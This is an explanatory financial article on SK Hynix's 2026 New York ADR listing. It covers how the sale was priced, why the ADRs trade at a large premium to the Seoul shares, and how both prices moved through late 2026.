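SK Hynix hired BofA Securities, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan as global coordinators to run the sale. Banks price a large share sale by building an order book. They ask investment funds how many shares they want and at what price, then use the answers to find a price at which they can sell all the shares, preferably to investors who will keep them. The company and the banks then agree on the price and decide how many shares each fund gets.

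Before the orders came in, three cornerstone investors had shown interest in buying up to $7 billion of ADRs between them. The 6 July prospectus named them as Baillie Gifford, Coatue Management and Situational Awareness Partners. Baillie Gifford is an Edinburgh fund manager known for holding technology stocks for many years, and Coatue is a New York technology investment firm.

Situational Awareness is the investment firm of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He founded it after publishing a long essay of the same name in 2024. The essay argued that AI systems able to do an AI researcher's work were plausible by 2027, and forecast enormous spending on data centres to train and run them. Anyone who believes the essay has good reason to want shares in the largest maker of HBM, so the firm's interest is partly a bet on its founder's forecasts.

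The $7 billion was non-binding. Each of the three cornerstone investors could buy more or less than it had indicated, or nothing, and the banks could choose to sell it less. The investors would pay the same price as everyone else. The prospectus states that the ADRs sold in the offering are freely transferable, except by the company's affiliates, so it did not require the cornerstone investors to hold theirs for any minimum period.

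An indication like this is still useful to a company because it shows other investors that well-known funds have studied the business and are willing to buy at the market price. It also gives the banks likely buyers for a good part of the sale from the start. The $7 billion was 24.9% of the expected total on 6 July. That figure had risen to 26% by the time of the pricing, according to Renaissance Capital's *SK hynix prices US IPO at $149* (2026), but only because the total had shrunk.

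### The order book

Demand was so high that SK Hynix turned out not to need the cornerstone investors. Orders approached $200 billion, according to deal terms reported by The Straits Times. That was about seven and a half times the value of the ADRs. The orders came mainly from long-term global funds, technology funds, sovereign wealth funds and institutions that specialise in Asia, according to *SK hynix Sets U.S. ADR Offering Price at $149* (Kim, 2026), a report for the Korean financial news site Edaily. Even if the three cornerstone investors had ordered the full $7 billion, they would have accounted for less than 4% of total orders.

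The $200 billion in orders probably overstates how much stock investors wanted. A fund that expects to receive a seventh of its order has an incentive to ask for more than it needs, and placing an order is free.

The banks filled some orders more fully than others. Nearly half of the ADRs, worth about $13 billion, went to the accounts that had placed the ten largest orders, an average of around $1.3 billion each. The $13 billion could have filled several thousand ordinary-sized orders, but banks usually favour big institutions, which they expect to be more stable owners. The names of the ten are not public. The cornerstone investors may be among them, and if they received the whole $7 billion, they would account for more than half of the ten's allocation.

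A few funds therefore owned a large share of the ADRs from the start. If the funds kept them, far fewer than 177.9 million would have been available to trade.

### The offer price

On 9 July, SK Hynix shares closed in Seoul at 2,186,000 won, several hours before the New York market opened. By early evening in Seoul, Financial News' *SK hynix Makes a Splashy Debut, Drawing Seven Times the Nasdaq Offering* (2026) had reported that orders exceeded seven times the size of the sale. The company and the four banks therefore knew the Seoul closing price and the strength of demand when they set the price at $149. According to the prospectus, they also considered the valuations of similar companies, SK Hynix's finances and prospects, and the state of the market.

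Most reports put the $149 offer price 2.9% or about 3% above the Seoul price. The final prospectus converts the Seoul close at the 2 July exchange rate of 1,538 won to the dollar, which gives $1,421.28 per share, or $142.13 per ADR, and a difference of 4.8%. The won had risen since then, and The Investor gives the Seoul close as about $1,450 per share at the newer rate. The Investor's figure is the better comparison because it is closer to what a buyer would have paid in Seoul that day.

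Pricing above the market is unusual. A company selling a large block of shares normally has to offer a discount, because the sale adds to the supply and buyers want compensation for taking so many at once. SK Hynix raised about $750 million more at the 3% premium than it would have at the Seoul price, and about $1.5 billion more than it would have at a 3% discount.

Korean rules would have allowed a bigger discount. The Financial Supervisory Service, the Korean market regulator, treats an issue of shares to a depositary as an allotment to a third party. The price in such an allotment can generally be no more than 10% below a base price, which is the volume-weighted average share price from the fifth to the third trading day before the buyers pay. The limit protects existing shareholders, who have no right to take part in the sale, from a company that sells shares too cheaply to someone else.

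ADR buyers were due to pay on 14 July, so the base period ran from 7 to 9 July. The shares averaged about 2,180,000 won on those days, which made the lowest permitted price about 1,960,000 won per share, or roughly $130 per ADR. At that price, the sale would have raised about $23 billion. SK Hynix had warned investors that the rule could limit its freedom to set the price, but demand was strong enough that it did not. If the market had fallen sharply and funds had insisted on a 15% discount, the company might have had to postpone the sale.

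According to The Straits Times, buyers expected the ADRs to trade above the Seoul shares because of restrictions on converting Seoul shares into ADRs. This gave them a reason to accept an offer price above Seoul's. The newspaper also took the pricing as a sign that SK Hynix was confident and did not want to sell the ADRs for much less than investors would pay. The ADRs still closed at $168.01 on their first day, giving buyers at the offer price a combined paper gain of about $3.4 billion. SK Hynix could have raised some of that money by setting a higher price, though perhaps not all of it, because a higher price would have deterred some funds.

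### The banks' fee and the missing extra shares

The banks bought the ADRs from SK Hynix for $147.55 each and sold them for $149. Their fee was the difference of $1.45 per ADR, or 0.97% of the price, which came to $257.5 million in total. The four coordinators took 97.5% of the ADRs, and ten smaller firms took the rest. If they divided the fee in the same proportions, each coordinator earned about $63 million.

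This percentage is low compared with smaller share sales, where fees are often several per cent. The banks promised to buy all the ADRs if they bought any, but they made that promise only after receiving orders for seven times as many, so they ran little risk of being left with unsold stock. Citigroup also earns money from the listing through its subsidiary Citibank, which charges fees as the depositary.

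SK Hynix also expected to pay $19.5 million in other expenses, which left it with about $26.23 billion. In its 6 July filing, it had estimated net proceeds of $28.0 billion at a price of $158.14 per share. At $149, that estimate would have been about $26.4 billion, so the banks' final fee was probably a little higher than the company had assumed. Even after the fee, SK Hynix received about 2% more per share than the Seoul price.

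The deal had no over-allotment option because of restrictions under Korean law. In most large American share sales, this option lets the banks buy extra shares from the company at the offer price, usually up to 15% of the original number. The banks sell these extra shares to investors at the start. If the price then rises, they use the option to get the shares they owe, and if it falls, they buy them in the market, which supports the price. SK Hynix's banks could still sell more ADRs than they had, but they would have to buy the extra ones in the market, at a loss if the price went up.

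The 20% rule would have ruled out an option of the usual size in any case. An option for another 15% would have added 2.7 million shares, and SK Hynix could add only 7,635 under the rule.

### The lock-up and the closing

The company promised not to sell any more shares, ADRs or securities convertible into them for 90 days after the date of the prospectus (until 7 October) without the consent of the four coordinators. Shares for staff and conversions of existing securities were exempt. This kind of promise, called a lock-up, reassures buyers that the company won't immediately add to the supply and push down the price. According to the prospectus, certain affiliates might agree to a similar restriction.

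The lock-up added little to what the law already required. SK Hynix couldn't issue more than a few thousand new shares without reducing SK Square's stake below the required 20%, and SK Square could sell only 1,527 of its SK Hynix shares. The lock-up mainly prevented SK Hynix from selling its remaining treasury shares. It didn't apply to outside investors such as Korea's National Pension Service, which held 8.1% of the company at the end of 2025 and could sell in Seoul at any time. Because the lock-up restricted only sales, SK Hynix could still buy back shares, which it decided to do in August.

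The ADRs started trading on Friday 10 July, before they had been issued. Nasdaq listed them under the temporary symbol SKHYV for "when-issued" trading, in which investors agree on a price and complete the trade once the security has been issued. Regular trading under the symbol SKHY was due to begin on Monday 13 July. The sale was scheduled to close on Tuesday 14 July, when the buyers would pay and Citibank would issue the ADRs. This sale allowed three business days between pricing and payment, compared with the usual one day for trades on American exchanges.

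Although the banks did not offer the ADRs to Korean investors, Korean law treats the issue of the underlying shares as a public offering if the securities can reach Korean residents within a year. SK Hynix therefore had to file a separate registration statement in Korean with the Financial Services Commission. It also had to report the issue to the finance ministry because it raised more than $50 million abroad.

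### How the sale ranks

News reports generally described the sale as the second largest in the world, after SpaceX's. That ranking depends on whether one counts the extra shares that banks sell under an over-allotment option. These can add 15% to a large share sale, and the figure given on the day of pricing often leaves them out.

| Company | Where it sold the shares | Raised at pricing (billion dollars) | With extra shares (billion dollars) |
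|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, 2026 | United States | 75 | 86 |
| SK Hynix, 2026 | United States | 26.5 | no option |
| Saudi Aramco, 2019 | Saudi Arabia | 25.6 | about 29.4 |
| Alibaba, 2014 | United States | 21.8 | about 25 |

The Straits Times and Yonhap put SpaceX's sale at $75 billion, while Gordon put it at $86 billion. The higher figure is almost exactly 15% above the lower one, so it very probably includes the extra shares. SpaceX is far ahead on either figure.

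SK Hynix's listing also raised more than that of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company that previously held the record for a foreign company in the United States. The difference is $4.7 billion without the extra shares and about $1.5 billion with them. The largest earlier US listing of a Korean company, online retailer Coupang's in 2021, raised $4.6 billion, according to Business Recorder.

SK Hynix raised more than the oil company Saudi Aramco had raised at pricing, but Aramco's banks later sold extra shares that took Aramco's total past SK Hynix's. SK Hynix therefore ranks third in the world by final total.

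Calling the sale an initial public offering (IPO) is a little misleading. Morningstar's *SK Hynix stock surges in US IPO* cites Renaissance Capital's ranking of it as the second-largest IPO on record, but SK Hynix had been listed in Seoul for decades. The company and its banks only had to decide how far above or below the current market price to sell, whereas Aramco had to set a price for shares that had never traded on an exchange.

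## Why the New York shares cost more than the Seoul shares

Buyers in the July sale paid about 3% more for ten ADRs than one Seoul share cost that day. By the third day of trading the gap had grown to 51%, and in mid-November it was still about 48%. The gap can last because SK Hynix caps ADRs at 2.5% of the company and the July sale filled the cap, so nobody can convert Seoul shares into ADRs and sell them in New York at the higher price. The size of the gap depends on demand for the ADRs, and some of the most eager buyers have been Koreans, who could have bought the same shares for less at home.

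### Measuring the premium

The ADR premium is the percentage by which ten ADRs cost more than one Seoul share:

premium = (10 × ADR price in dollars × won per dollar ÷ Seoul share price in won) − 1

On 24 August the ADR closed at $155.37, or about 215,000 won, and the Seoul share closed at 1.67 million won, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Ten ADRs therefore cost 2.15 million won, which is 480,000 won, or about 29%, more than one Seoul share.

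Seoul closes about seven hours before New York opens in summer, so most published figures for the premium compare prices from different times of day, and a single day's figure can be off by ten points or more when prices move fast. On Monday 13 July the Seoul share fell by 15.4%, and 서울신문's *美선 13.1% 급등, 韓선 역대 최대 15.4% 폭락* (2026) put the premium at 37.1%, using Friday's closing price in New York. The ADRs then fell by 9.3% in Monday's US session, which brought the day's premium down to 24.8%, according to 헤럴드경제's *SK hynix ADR premium surges to 51% above local shares*. By Tuesday afternoon in Seoul it was 19%, according to Lee (2026), in *SK hynix ADRs to follow Seoul-listed shares as premium narrows*.

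| Date (2026) | ADR premium | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | about 3% | SK Hynix prices the sale |
| 10 July | 14–16% | First day of trading |
| 13 July | 25% | Seoul share falls by 15% |
| 14 July | 51% | ADR rises by 27% as options begin trading |
| 17 July | 25% | |
| 22 July | 33% | |
| 27 July | 16% | |
| 19 August | about 40% | SK Hynix announces its buyback |
| 24 August | 29% | |
| 14 October | 45% | |
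| 10 November | 49% | |
| 13 November | about 48% | |

The premium swung widely in July and has been high since the autumn. It had halved from its peak by 17 July, when 세계일보's *SK하이닉스 ADR 프리미엄 25%…본주 가격 상승 이끌까* put it at 24.6%. *美 50% 비싼 SK하이닉스···ADR 프리미엄 언제까지* (노, 2026) reported 45.4% for 14 October, and *SK하이닉스 ADR 美서 49% 비싼데…본주 바꿔 팔 수 없는 이유* (이데일리, 2026) put it at 49% on 10 November. On 13 November the ADR closed at $132, while a tenth of a Seoul share cost about $90, according to *SK海力士美股ADR溢價衝上48% 對沖基金大舉進場套利* (方, 2026).

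The time difference can't explain a gap that lasts for months. Crypto traders also trade two contracts, one that tracks the Seoul share and one that tracks the ADR. These implied a premium of 48.4% on 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trader's SK hynix Net Short Exposure Falls to $3.59 Million* (2026). That is very close to the figure from the two stock exchanges.

### Why arbitrage doesn't close the gap

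Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. If Seoul shares had been freely convertible into ADRs, a trader on 24 August could have bought one for 1.67 million won, deposited it with the custodian, received ten new ADRs and sold them in New York for 2.15 million won. Arbitrage by many traders would have raised the price in Seoul and lowered it in New York until the gap only just covered the costs of the trade.

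This trade depends on the depositary, Citibank, issuing new ADRs, which it can't do. Rhee Yunsu, chief executive of the Korea Securities Depository, which holds the underlying shares, said on 23 July that SK Hynix had capped ADRs at 2.5% of its shares and that the July sale had used the full amount. New ADRs would be possible only if existing holders first exchanged theirs for Seoul shares, according to 赵, in *转换额度耗尽！SK海力士ADR套利窗口关闭，此前价差一度高达51%*. SK Hynix confirmed the limit on its earnings call on 29 July. The limit is 17.79 million shares, the same number issued for the sale, according to 조 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "ADR 발행한도 원주 기준 1,779만주…추가 확대는 미정"*.

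The cap comes from Korean rules and the company's own decision. Korean rules require the depositary to get SK Hynix's consent before accepting more shares than the company first deposited. American rules allow far more ADRs. The form registering them with the US regulator covers 1.78 billion, ten times the number sold and about a quarter of the company, according to 헤럴드경제's *같은 하이닉스 주식인데"…ADR 프리미엄에 개미들 '고심'*.

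Holders can convert ADRs into Seoul shares without government approval, which puts a floor under the ADR price. If ten ADRs cost clearly less than one Seoul share, traders would buy them, surrender them and sell the share in Seoul. The fee of up to 5 cents per ADR is tiny at these prices. The floor is not exact, because the Seoul price may fall while the ADRs are being surrendered.

The floor falls whenever the Seoul share does, and it was also well below the ADR's price. On 24 August a tenth of a Seoul share cost about $121, so the ADR could have fallen by 22% before anyone had a reason to surrender it for the underlying stock.

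The ADR price has no matching ceiling, because the number of ADRs is capped at 177.9 million and extra demand can only raise their price. A holder who surrendered ten ADRs on 24 August would have exchanged securities worth 2.15 million won for a share worth 1.67 million won. Nobody had done so by then, according to Korea Securities Depository figures in Korea JoongAng Daily. As long as the premium lasts, holders have no reason to surrender ADRs, and unless some do, the cap prevents the issue of new ADRs that would reduce the premium.

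SK Hynix warned in its prospectus that holders who exchange ADRs for the underlying shares may not be allowed to deposit those shares again for ADRs, because the company might refuse its consent or not make a filing that the Korean authorities require. A Yonhap report of 10 July, published by 파이낸셜뉴스 as *TSMC 사례처럼…하이닉스 ADR, '역김치 프리미엄' 형성되나* (2026), said that investors could convert shares into ADRs without a filing as long as the total stayed within the amount already issued. But SK Hynix said on its earnings call that a filing might be necessary and would usually take several weeks or more, according to 서, in *SK하이닉스 ADR 30일부터 전환…차익거래는 '제한적'*.

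Investors who already own ADRs can profit from the gap more simply, by selling them and buying shares in Seoul. On 24 August a fund could have sold 100 ADRs, which represent ten shares, and bought nearly 13 shares in Seoul. Kim Soo-hyun, head of research at DS Investment & Securities, argued in July, when the premium was 19%, that it could not widen indefinitely because global investors would buy the cheaper shares. By November it had more than doubled. Every fund that sells its ADRs has to find a buyer, so these trades don't reduce the number of ADRs. The premium narrows only when too few investors are willing to pay it to hold all the ADRs, which represent just 2.4% of the company.

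### The closed books and the jump of 14 July

For the first three weeks, investors could not convert Seoul shares into ADRs or ADRs into Seoul shares. Citibank kept its books closed until 29 July because holders could not transfer the new Seoul shares before the Korea Exchange listed them, according to The Straits Times' *SK Hynix's US-listed shares soar to 51% premium over South Korean stock*. Park Sanghyun, founder of the research firm Clepsydra Capital, said at the time that borrowing ADRs to bet against them was also "nearly impossible". Investors who thought the ADRs were too expensive could therefore do little except sell any they owned.

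In these conditions the ADR rose by 27.3% on 14 July, from about $152 to $193.92. At that price ten ADRs were worth about 2.89 million won, against 1.91 million for one Seoul share. Options on the ADR began trading that day, and many investors bought call options, which pay off if the price rises. Dealers who sell calls usually buy some of the underlying security to protect themselves. Barclays also began covering the ADR that day, with a target price of $330, more than twice the previous day's close.

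Leveraged exchange-traded funds that aim for twice the ADR's daily return also started that day. They have to buy after a rise and sell after a fall. Suppose a fund has $100 million in assets and $200 million of exposure to the ADR. If the ADR rises by 10%, the fund's assets grow to $120 million and its exposure to $220 million. To double the next day's return, it needs $240 million of exposure, so it buys another $20 million. Funds that bet on a fall must also buy after a rise, because their bet has become too large for their remaining assets.

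Analysts quoted by 헤럴드경제 attributed the jump to the options and the leveraged funds. This is plausible because a few large investors had received almost half of the ADRs and may not have been selling. But the funds were new and probably still small, and nobody has published figures on how much buying each source produced. By 17 July the ADR was back to $154.03, almost exactly its price before the jump, which suggests a temporary surge in buying rather than a lasting change in what investors thought the company was worth.

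Some Korean analysts expected the gap to narrow once Citibank opened its books for conversions. Lee Jong-wook of Samsung Securities said arbitrageurs could deposit Seoul shares and sell the new ADRs, which would raise the Seoul price. Conversion into Seoul shares opened on 30 July, but the cap still blocked the trade Lee described. The premium rose from 16% on 27 July to 29% four weeks later. The closed books may have made July's swings worse, but they can't explain the premium since then.

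### What the buyers are paying for

The cap allows the premium to persist, and convenience is the obvious reason American investors pay it. James Mackintosh, a Wall Street Journal columnist, wrote that most large US brokers don't offer online trading in Korean shares, so a private investor may have to order by phone. Korea also taxes share trading, while the United States does not. Trading and safekeeping cost less in New York, and ADRs have tax advantages for some American funds. Mackintosh thought these advantages together were worth a premium of a few percentage points.

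Convenience alone hardly seems worth an extra 480,000 won on a share that costs 1.67 million won. SK Hynix's shares also trade in Frankfurt, and 方 reports that on 13 November they cost about the same there as in Seoul, so European investors could buy outside Korea without paying the premium. American funds that may hold only US-listed securities can't do this, so the ADR may be worth much more than a few percentage points extra to them. It is unknown how much of the demand comes from such funds.

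Dollar investors who buy the ADR still bear most of the currency risk, though Korea JoongAng Daily also lists the absence of that risk among the reasons for the premium. The ADR trades in dollars, but it represents a share whose price and dividends are in won. If the won falls by 10% against the dollar and nothing else changes, the underlying share is worth 10% less in dollars, and the ADR should fall with it.

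Index funds are a better explanation for the premium in the autumn, since they have to buy the ADR even when the Seoul share is much cheaper. The largest US chip fund, SMH, would have needed about an eighth of all the ADRs when its index added SK Hynix in September. The supply was fixed, so the fund would have had to buy them from existing holders, who could ask for a higher price. The premium rose from 29% in late August to 45% in mid-October, which fits this account, although other buyers may have been just as important.

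Investors may also have bought the ADRs in the hope of selling them later to index funds, and such buying can raise the price long before any index fund buys. Park Seok-hyun, a strategist at Woori Bank, said in August that there was a clear possibility the ADR would join major indexes by the end of 2027. Kim Min-gyu of KB Securities thought it could enter the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index as early as September 2027.

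### Korean buyers of the expensive version

Korean investors bought a net $877.36 million of the ADRs between 10 July and 24 August, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The ADR was their second-largest foreign purchase in that period, behind a fund designed to return three times the daily return of American chip stocks. The buyers were mostly small investors. Soon after the listing, about 84,000 customers of nine Korean brokerages held 1.36 million ADRs, worth around 4 million won per person.

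Taxes make Koreans' purchases of the New York shares look even stranger. Koreans generally pay no tax on gains from shares listed at home, but they pay 22% on annual gains above 2.5 million won from foreign shares (Lee, 2026, *Koreans can buy SK hynix shares at home*). A Korean who made 10 million won on ADRs would owe 1.65 million won, but would usually owe nothing on the same profit in Seoul.

Korean buyers gave practical reasons in online forums. An ADR cost about an eighth as much as a Seoul share on 24 August, which made it easier to buy a little at a time, and ADRs trade in the evening and overnight in Korea, after the home market has closed. Some buyers thought the ADR fell less and recovered faster than the Seoul share, while others expected Americans to keep paying more. Owen Lamont of the investment firm Acadian Asset Management could understand foreigners buying the ADRs, but he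 called the Koreans' behaviour "absolutely crazy".

Even so, a Korean who bought the ADR on 24 August had lost less by 13 November, before tax, than one who bought at home, because the premium had grown. The ADR fell by 15%, from $155.37 to $132, while a tenth of a Seoul share fell by about 25% in dollars, from $121 to $90. Mackintosh had argued similarly in July that a buyer who pays a premium gets it back on selling if it hasn't changed. But if the premium disappeared from its November level and the Seoul share did not move, the ADR would lose about a third of its value.

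Korean purchases alone can't explain the premium. At the 24 August price, $877 million would have bought about 5.6 million ADRs, or 3% of the total. SMH would have needed to buy about four times as much. Still, when the supply is fixed and large funds are holding their ADRs, a modest group of determined buyers can move the price. Koreans had bought $675.5 million of the $877 million by late July, so their purchases probably mattered more to the premium in July than in the autumn.

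### TSMC and other shares with two prices

The ADRs of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, trade under rules much like SK Hynix's. Holders can convert the ADRs into Taiwanese shares, but converting shares into ADRs requires special approval. TSMC's ADR premium has averaged 12.6% over the past five years, according to Bloomberg data that 赵 cites.

The average premium depends heavily on the years chosen. It was above 100% at times in the early 2000s, according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士ADR溢價 飆至51%*. By Mackintosh's figures, it averaged only 3.2% from 2010 to 2020 and has averaged 15% since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Conversion was also restricted from 2010 to 2020, so the restriction alone need not produce a large premium. Premiums of 15% or more seem to require a boom in American demand as well. The 3.2% is a fair estimate of what easier access to an Asian chip share is worth in ordinary times.

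Some analysts expect SK Hynix's Seoul shares to catch up, partly because of what happened at TSMC. The premium on TSMC's ADRs reached 24% to 26% early in the AI rally and later fell to 14%. According to Kim of DS Investment & Securities, TSMC's Taiwanese shares eventually rose about three-quarters as much as its ADRs. Kim predicted that the listing alone would add 8% to 18% to SK Hynix's Seoul share price. Lee Jung-bin of Shinhan Securities also expected most of the adjustment to come from a rise in Seoul rather than a fall in New York, Newspim reported.

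SK Hynix's premium has so far been almost twice TSMC's highest level in the AI rally. One difference is the supply of ADRs. TSMC's have grown from 2.9% of the company when first issued to 20.5%, while SK Hynix's are stuck at 2.4%. But TSMC's premium has stayed above 10% even with that many ADRs, so a larger supply may reduce SK Hynix's premium without removing it.

Research on other shares with two prices also suggests that such gaps can last. Kenneth Froot and Emil Dabora studied pairs of linked companies in *How are stock prices affected by the location of trade?* (1999). Royal Dutch and Shell, for example, divided their combined profits 60:40, so Royal Dutch should have been worth one and a half times as much as Shell. At times, market prices departed from that ratio by more than 30%. Each share tended to move with the stock market where it mainly traded, even though both depended on the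 same profits. SK Hynix's two securities showed a similar pattern on 13 July, when the Korean market crashed and the Seoul share fell by 15%, while the ADR fell by only 9%.

Price gaps between the two markets are usually tiny when investors can freely convert shares from one to the other. In *Multi-market trading and arbitrage* (2010), Louis Gagnon and Andrew Karolyi compared simultaneous prices for 506 foreign companies with US listings and found an average difference of about 0.05%, with some extreme exceptions. The differences tended to be larger for shares whose own price swings made an arbitrage position risky to hold. Conversion is blocked for SK Hynix, and its share price is also very volatile.

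### What it costs to bet on a smaller gap

Without conversion, an investor can still bet that the two prices will come together by buying Seoul shares and selling short (selling borrowed) ADRs. If SK Hynix does badly, the gain on the ADRs roughly offsets the loss on the Seoul shares. The investor profits if the premium shrinks and loses if it grows. Unlike true arbitrage, the bet doesn't lock in a profit on the day of the trade, and there is no date by which it must pay off.

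A fund that bought one Seoul share and sold ten ADRs short on 24 August would have lost roughly $73 by 13 November, or 6% of what it paid for the share, because the difference in price grew from about $347 to about $420. It would also have paid a fee to borrow the ADRs.

The same bet would have gone far worse in July. A fund that had managed to borrow ADRs and placed the bet at the close on 13 July would have lost about $416 on ten ADRs the next day and gained only about $43 on the Seoul share. That is a loss of 30% of the share's price in one day. A short seller has to give the lender more cash or securities as the price rises, and a fund that runs out must close its position while the price is high. The premium halved by the end of that week, but a fund forced out on Tuesday would not have benefited.

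Lee reported that volatility, a measure of how widely a price swings, was above 100% for the Seoul share and 200% for the ADR in the first weeks after the listing. For most large companies it is well under 50%. Banks had already restricted hedge funds' bets on SK Hynix and Samsung in June after wild price moves, although some large lenders still considered new orders case by case, according to The Business Times' *Global banks curb hedge fund bets on SK Hynix, Samsung* (2026). Such limits would make it harder for funds to buy enough shares in Seoul to affect the price gap.

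Some investors initially made the opposite bet, buying the ADRs and selling the Seoul shares short. UBS and several other foreign firms had recommended this to clients before trading began, 파이낸셜뉴스 reported. The ADRs' premium was only 3% at the offer price and could not fall much below zero, so the potential loss was small, while the potential gain had no limit. Anyone who got ADRs in the sale and also shorted the Seoul shares made money on the first day.

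By November the premium looked more likely to narrow. Tej Johar, a portfolio manager at Trium Capital, was buying shares in Seoul and Frankfurt and shorting the ADRs, so borrowing ADRs had evidently become possible. Johar argued that managers would struggle to justify to their clients paying 48% more for an identical asset. Trium put the potential profit from closing the gap at up to $8 billion. That is close to the total premium on all the ADRs (177.9 million times $42 is about $7.5 billion), so it reflects the size of the mispricing rather than what any fund could earn.

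### Ways to narrow the gap

SK Hynix could raise the cap and let investors deposit existing Seoul shares. Because this would create no new shares, it would not dilute existing shareholders or reduce SK Square's 20% stake. The American registration already has room for the additional deposits. SK Hynix made the main filing under Korea's foreign exchange rules when it listed, so later movements of shares between the two exchanges require only a report after the fact. The company might still have to file a securities registration statement with the Financial Services Commission, and 赵 noted in July that it was unclear whether further regulatory approval was needed.

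On the July earnings call, SK Hynix said it would review a larger ADR programme in light of market conditions and regulation, but had decided nothing. In November, 이데일리 still described the cap as full and arbitrage as effectively blocked. SK Hynix may be reluctant because the investors who bought its ADRs would bear part of the cost of an expansion. They paid $149 in July and were already losing money at $132. The company would also receive nothing from the conversions, and the profits would go to the traders who converted their shares first.

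SK Hynix could keep those profits for its shareholders by buying shares in Seoul and selling them as ADRs itself. It considered buying treasury shares for this purpose before the July sale, but the need for a special shareholder resolution and other procedures might have made it miss the right moment to list, according to 서's *"유증해도 희석 2.5%"…주주 달래기 총력*. The revised Commercial Act is a further obstacle because it generally requires companies to cancel treasury shares.

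Issuing more new shares would also add ADRs, but because of SK Square's 20% minimum, SK Hynix would first have to buy and cancel about as many shares as it wanted to issue. At 13 November prices, it would pay about $900 for each Seoul share it cancelled and could sell a new one as ten ADRs for up to $1,320. Doing this with 1% of the company would bring in about $3 billion more than it cost, before fees and taxes. The real gain would be smaller, because the purchases would raise the Seoul price and the new supply would lower the ADR price. KB Securities' Kim pointed to TSMC's gradual increase in ADRs as a precedent for managing the premium this way.

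Buying back Seoul shares without issuing more ADRs can narrow the gap only by raising the Seoul price. The premium fell from about 40% to 29% in the five days after SK Hynix announced its August buyback, but by mid-October it had risen to 45%.

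## How the shares moved from July to December 2026

SK Hynix's Seoul shares fell 43% between 9 July, when the company priced the sale, and 4 December. Investors who bought ADRs at the offer price lost 11% over the same period. By then SK Hynix's quarterly profit had more than doubled since the start of the year, but investors had come to doubt that such profits would last. Most of the large falls followed news about AI spending in general rather than about SK Hynix.

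### Prices and returns

| Date (2026) | ADR (dollars) | Seoul share (won) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | – | 2,919,000 | Record close |
| 9 July | 149.00 (offer price) | 2,186,000 | SK Hynix prices the sale |
| 10 July | 168.01 (first trade 170.00) | about 2,230,000 | First day of trading |
| 13 July | about 152 | about 1,890,000 | Korean market crashes |
| 24 August | 155.37 | 1,670,000 | |
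| 4 November | – | 1,396,000 | A week after record results |
| 13 November | 131.79 | about 1,200,000 | Nvidia's chief executive has resigned |
| 20 November | about 104 | 1,113,000 | AI shares fall across Asia |
| 25 November | – | about 1,030,000 | Seoul share falls by 11% |
| 3 December | 140.42 | 1,337,000 | |
| 4 December | 132.32 (during the session) | 1,253,000 | Report of weak revenue at OpenAI |

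The Seoul share fell from 2,186,000 won on 9 July to 1,253,000 won on 4 December. The won rose by about 14% against the dollar over that period, so the loss was smaller in dollars. SiliconANGLE's *Shares of memory chip giant SK hynix rise after it bags $26.5B* (2026) put the July price at about $1,449. At the 4 December exchange rate, the share cost about $947, or 35% less.

The ADR premium accounts for the rest of the difference. At the offer price, ten ADRs cost about 3% more than one Seoul share. They cost about 40% more on 4 December, when the ADR last traded at $132.32, according to MarketBeat's *SK hynix (NASDAQ:SKHY) Shares Down 5.8%*. If the premium had stayed at 3%, the ADR would have cost about $97, and its first buyers would have lost 35% too. Their smaller loss therefore depends on other investors continuing to pay the premium.

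The third-quarter dividend of 20,000 won per Seoul share adds about one percentage point to both returns, before tax and fees. Investors who bought ADRs at the first-day close lost 21% and did worse than those who bought them in the sale. Long-standing shareholders in Seoul were still well ahead, since the price on 4 December was nearly double the highest close of 2025.

### The July falls

The Seoul shares fell 15.4% on 13 July, their steepest drop ever. *SK hynix shares plunge after blockbuster Nasdaq ADR debut* (Chen, 2026) attributes the drop to profit-taking, worries about earnings and a possible shift by investors from the Seoul shares into the ADRs. Lee also cites growing concern that the AI boom might be close to its peak. A shift into the ADRs would help explain why the Seoul shares fell further than the ADRs, which lost 9%. But since the ADRs fell too, investors must also have lowered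 their view of the company.

Later that month SK Hynix published second-quarter results that fell short of forecasts, though the size of the shortfall is unclear. The shares dropped by as much as 20% in one session, according to IBTimes Australia's *Is It a Good Time to Buy SK Hynix Stock?*. Revenue still grew by about 50% from the first quarter, to about 80 trillion won. This figure is calculated by subtracting first- and third-quarter revenue from the 237 trillion won that iNews24's *반도체주 급락 속…SK하이닉스, '100조 주주환원' 재확인* (2026) reports for the first nine months of the year.

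### The October results

By late October the Seoul share had lost more than another fifth of its value. The ADR performed much better. Its average price over the fifty trading days to early December was about $148, even including the November lows, so it must have been above the offer price for much of October.

The lock-up ended on 7 October. This probably had little effect on either share price, because SK Hynix could hardly issue more shares anyway and was buying back its own.

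On 28 October SK Hynix reported third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion (Nam, *SK hynix pledges to return $75 bil. to shareholders*, 2026). Operating profit is revenue minus production, research and administrative costs. Analysts had expected just under 77 trillion (AktienCheck, *SK hynix Aktie stürzt um 6,3%*, 2026), so this time the company beat the forecasts by about 8%. It earned 77% more from its chip business in that quarter than in all of 2025.

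Rosenblatt Securities raised its price target that day from $320 to $400 per ADR, and Needham raised its target from $220 to $235, although Cantor Fitzgerald had cut its target from $300 to $250 two days earlier. The share price did not recover after the results, and a week later the Seoul share closed at 1,396,000 won, 52% below its record.

### The November sell-off

In the first week of November, investors feared that the United States would regulate AI more tightly. Stricter rules for data centres could lead technology companies to buy fewer processors, and so fewer memory chips. On 6 November, SK Hynix shares fell by 10.4% and the KOSPI, Korea's main share index, fell by 6.0%, according to *Black Friday* (Park, 2026).

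Foreign investors sold about 5.4 trillion won of SK Hynix shares in one week, and their stake fell to 48.3%, the lowest in about five years, according to AktienCheck's *SK hynix Aktie: Zurück über 1,3 Millionen Won*. Those shares were only about 0.6% of the company, but evidently few buyers were willing to take even that many without a large discount.

Nvidia announced on 12 November that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned with immediate effect. The resignation was part of the fallout from his admission of an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press report. SK Hynix depends on Nvidia more than other large memory makers do, and its ADR fell in each session up to 16 November.

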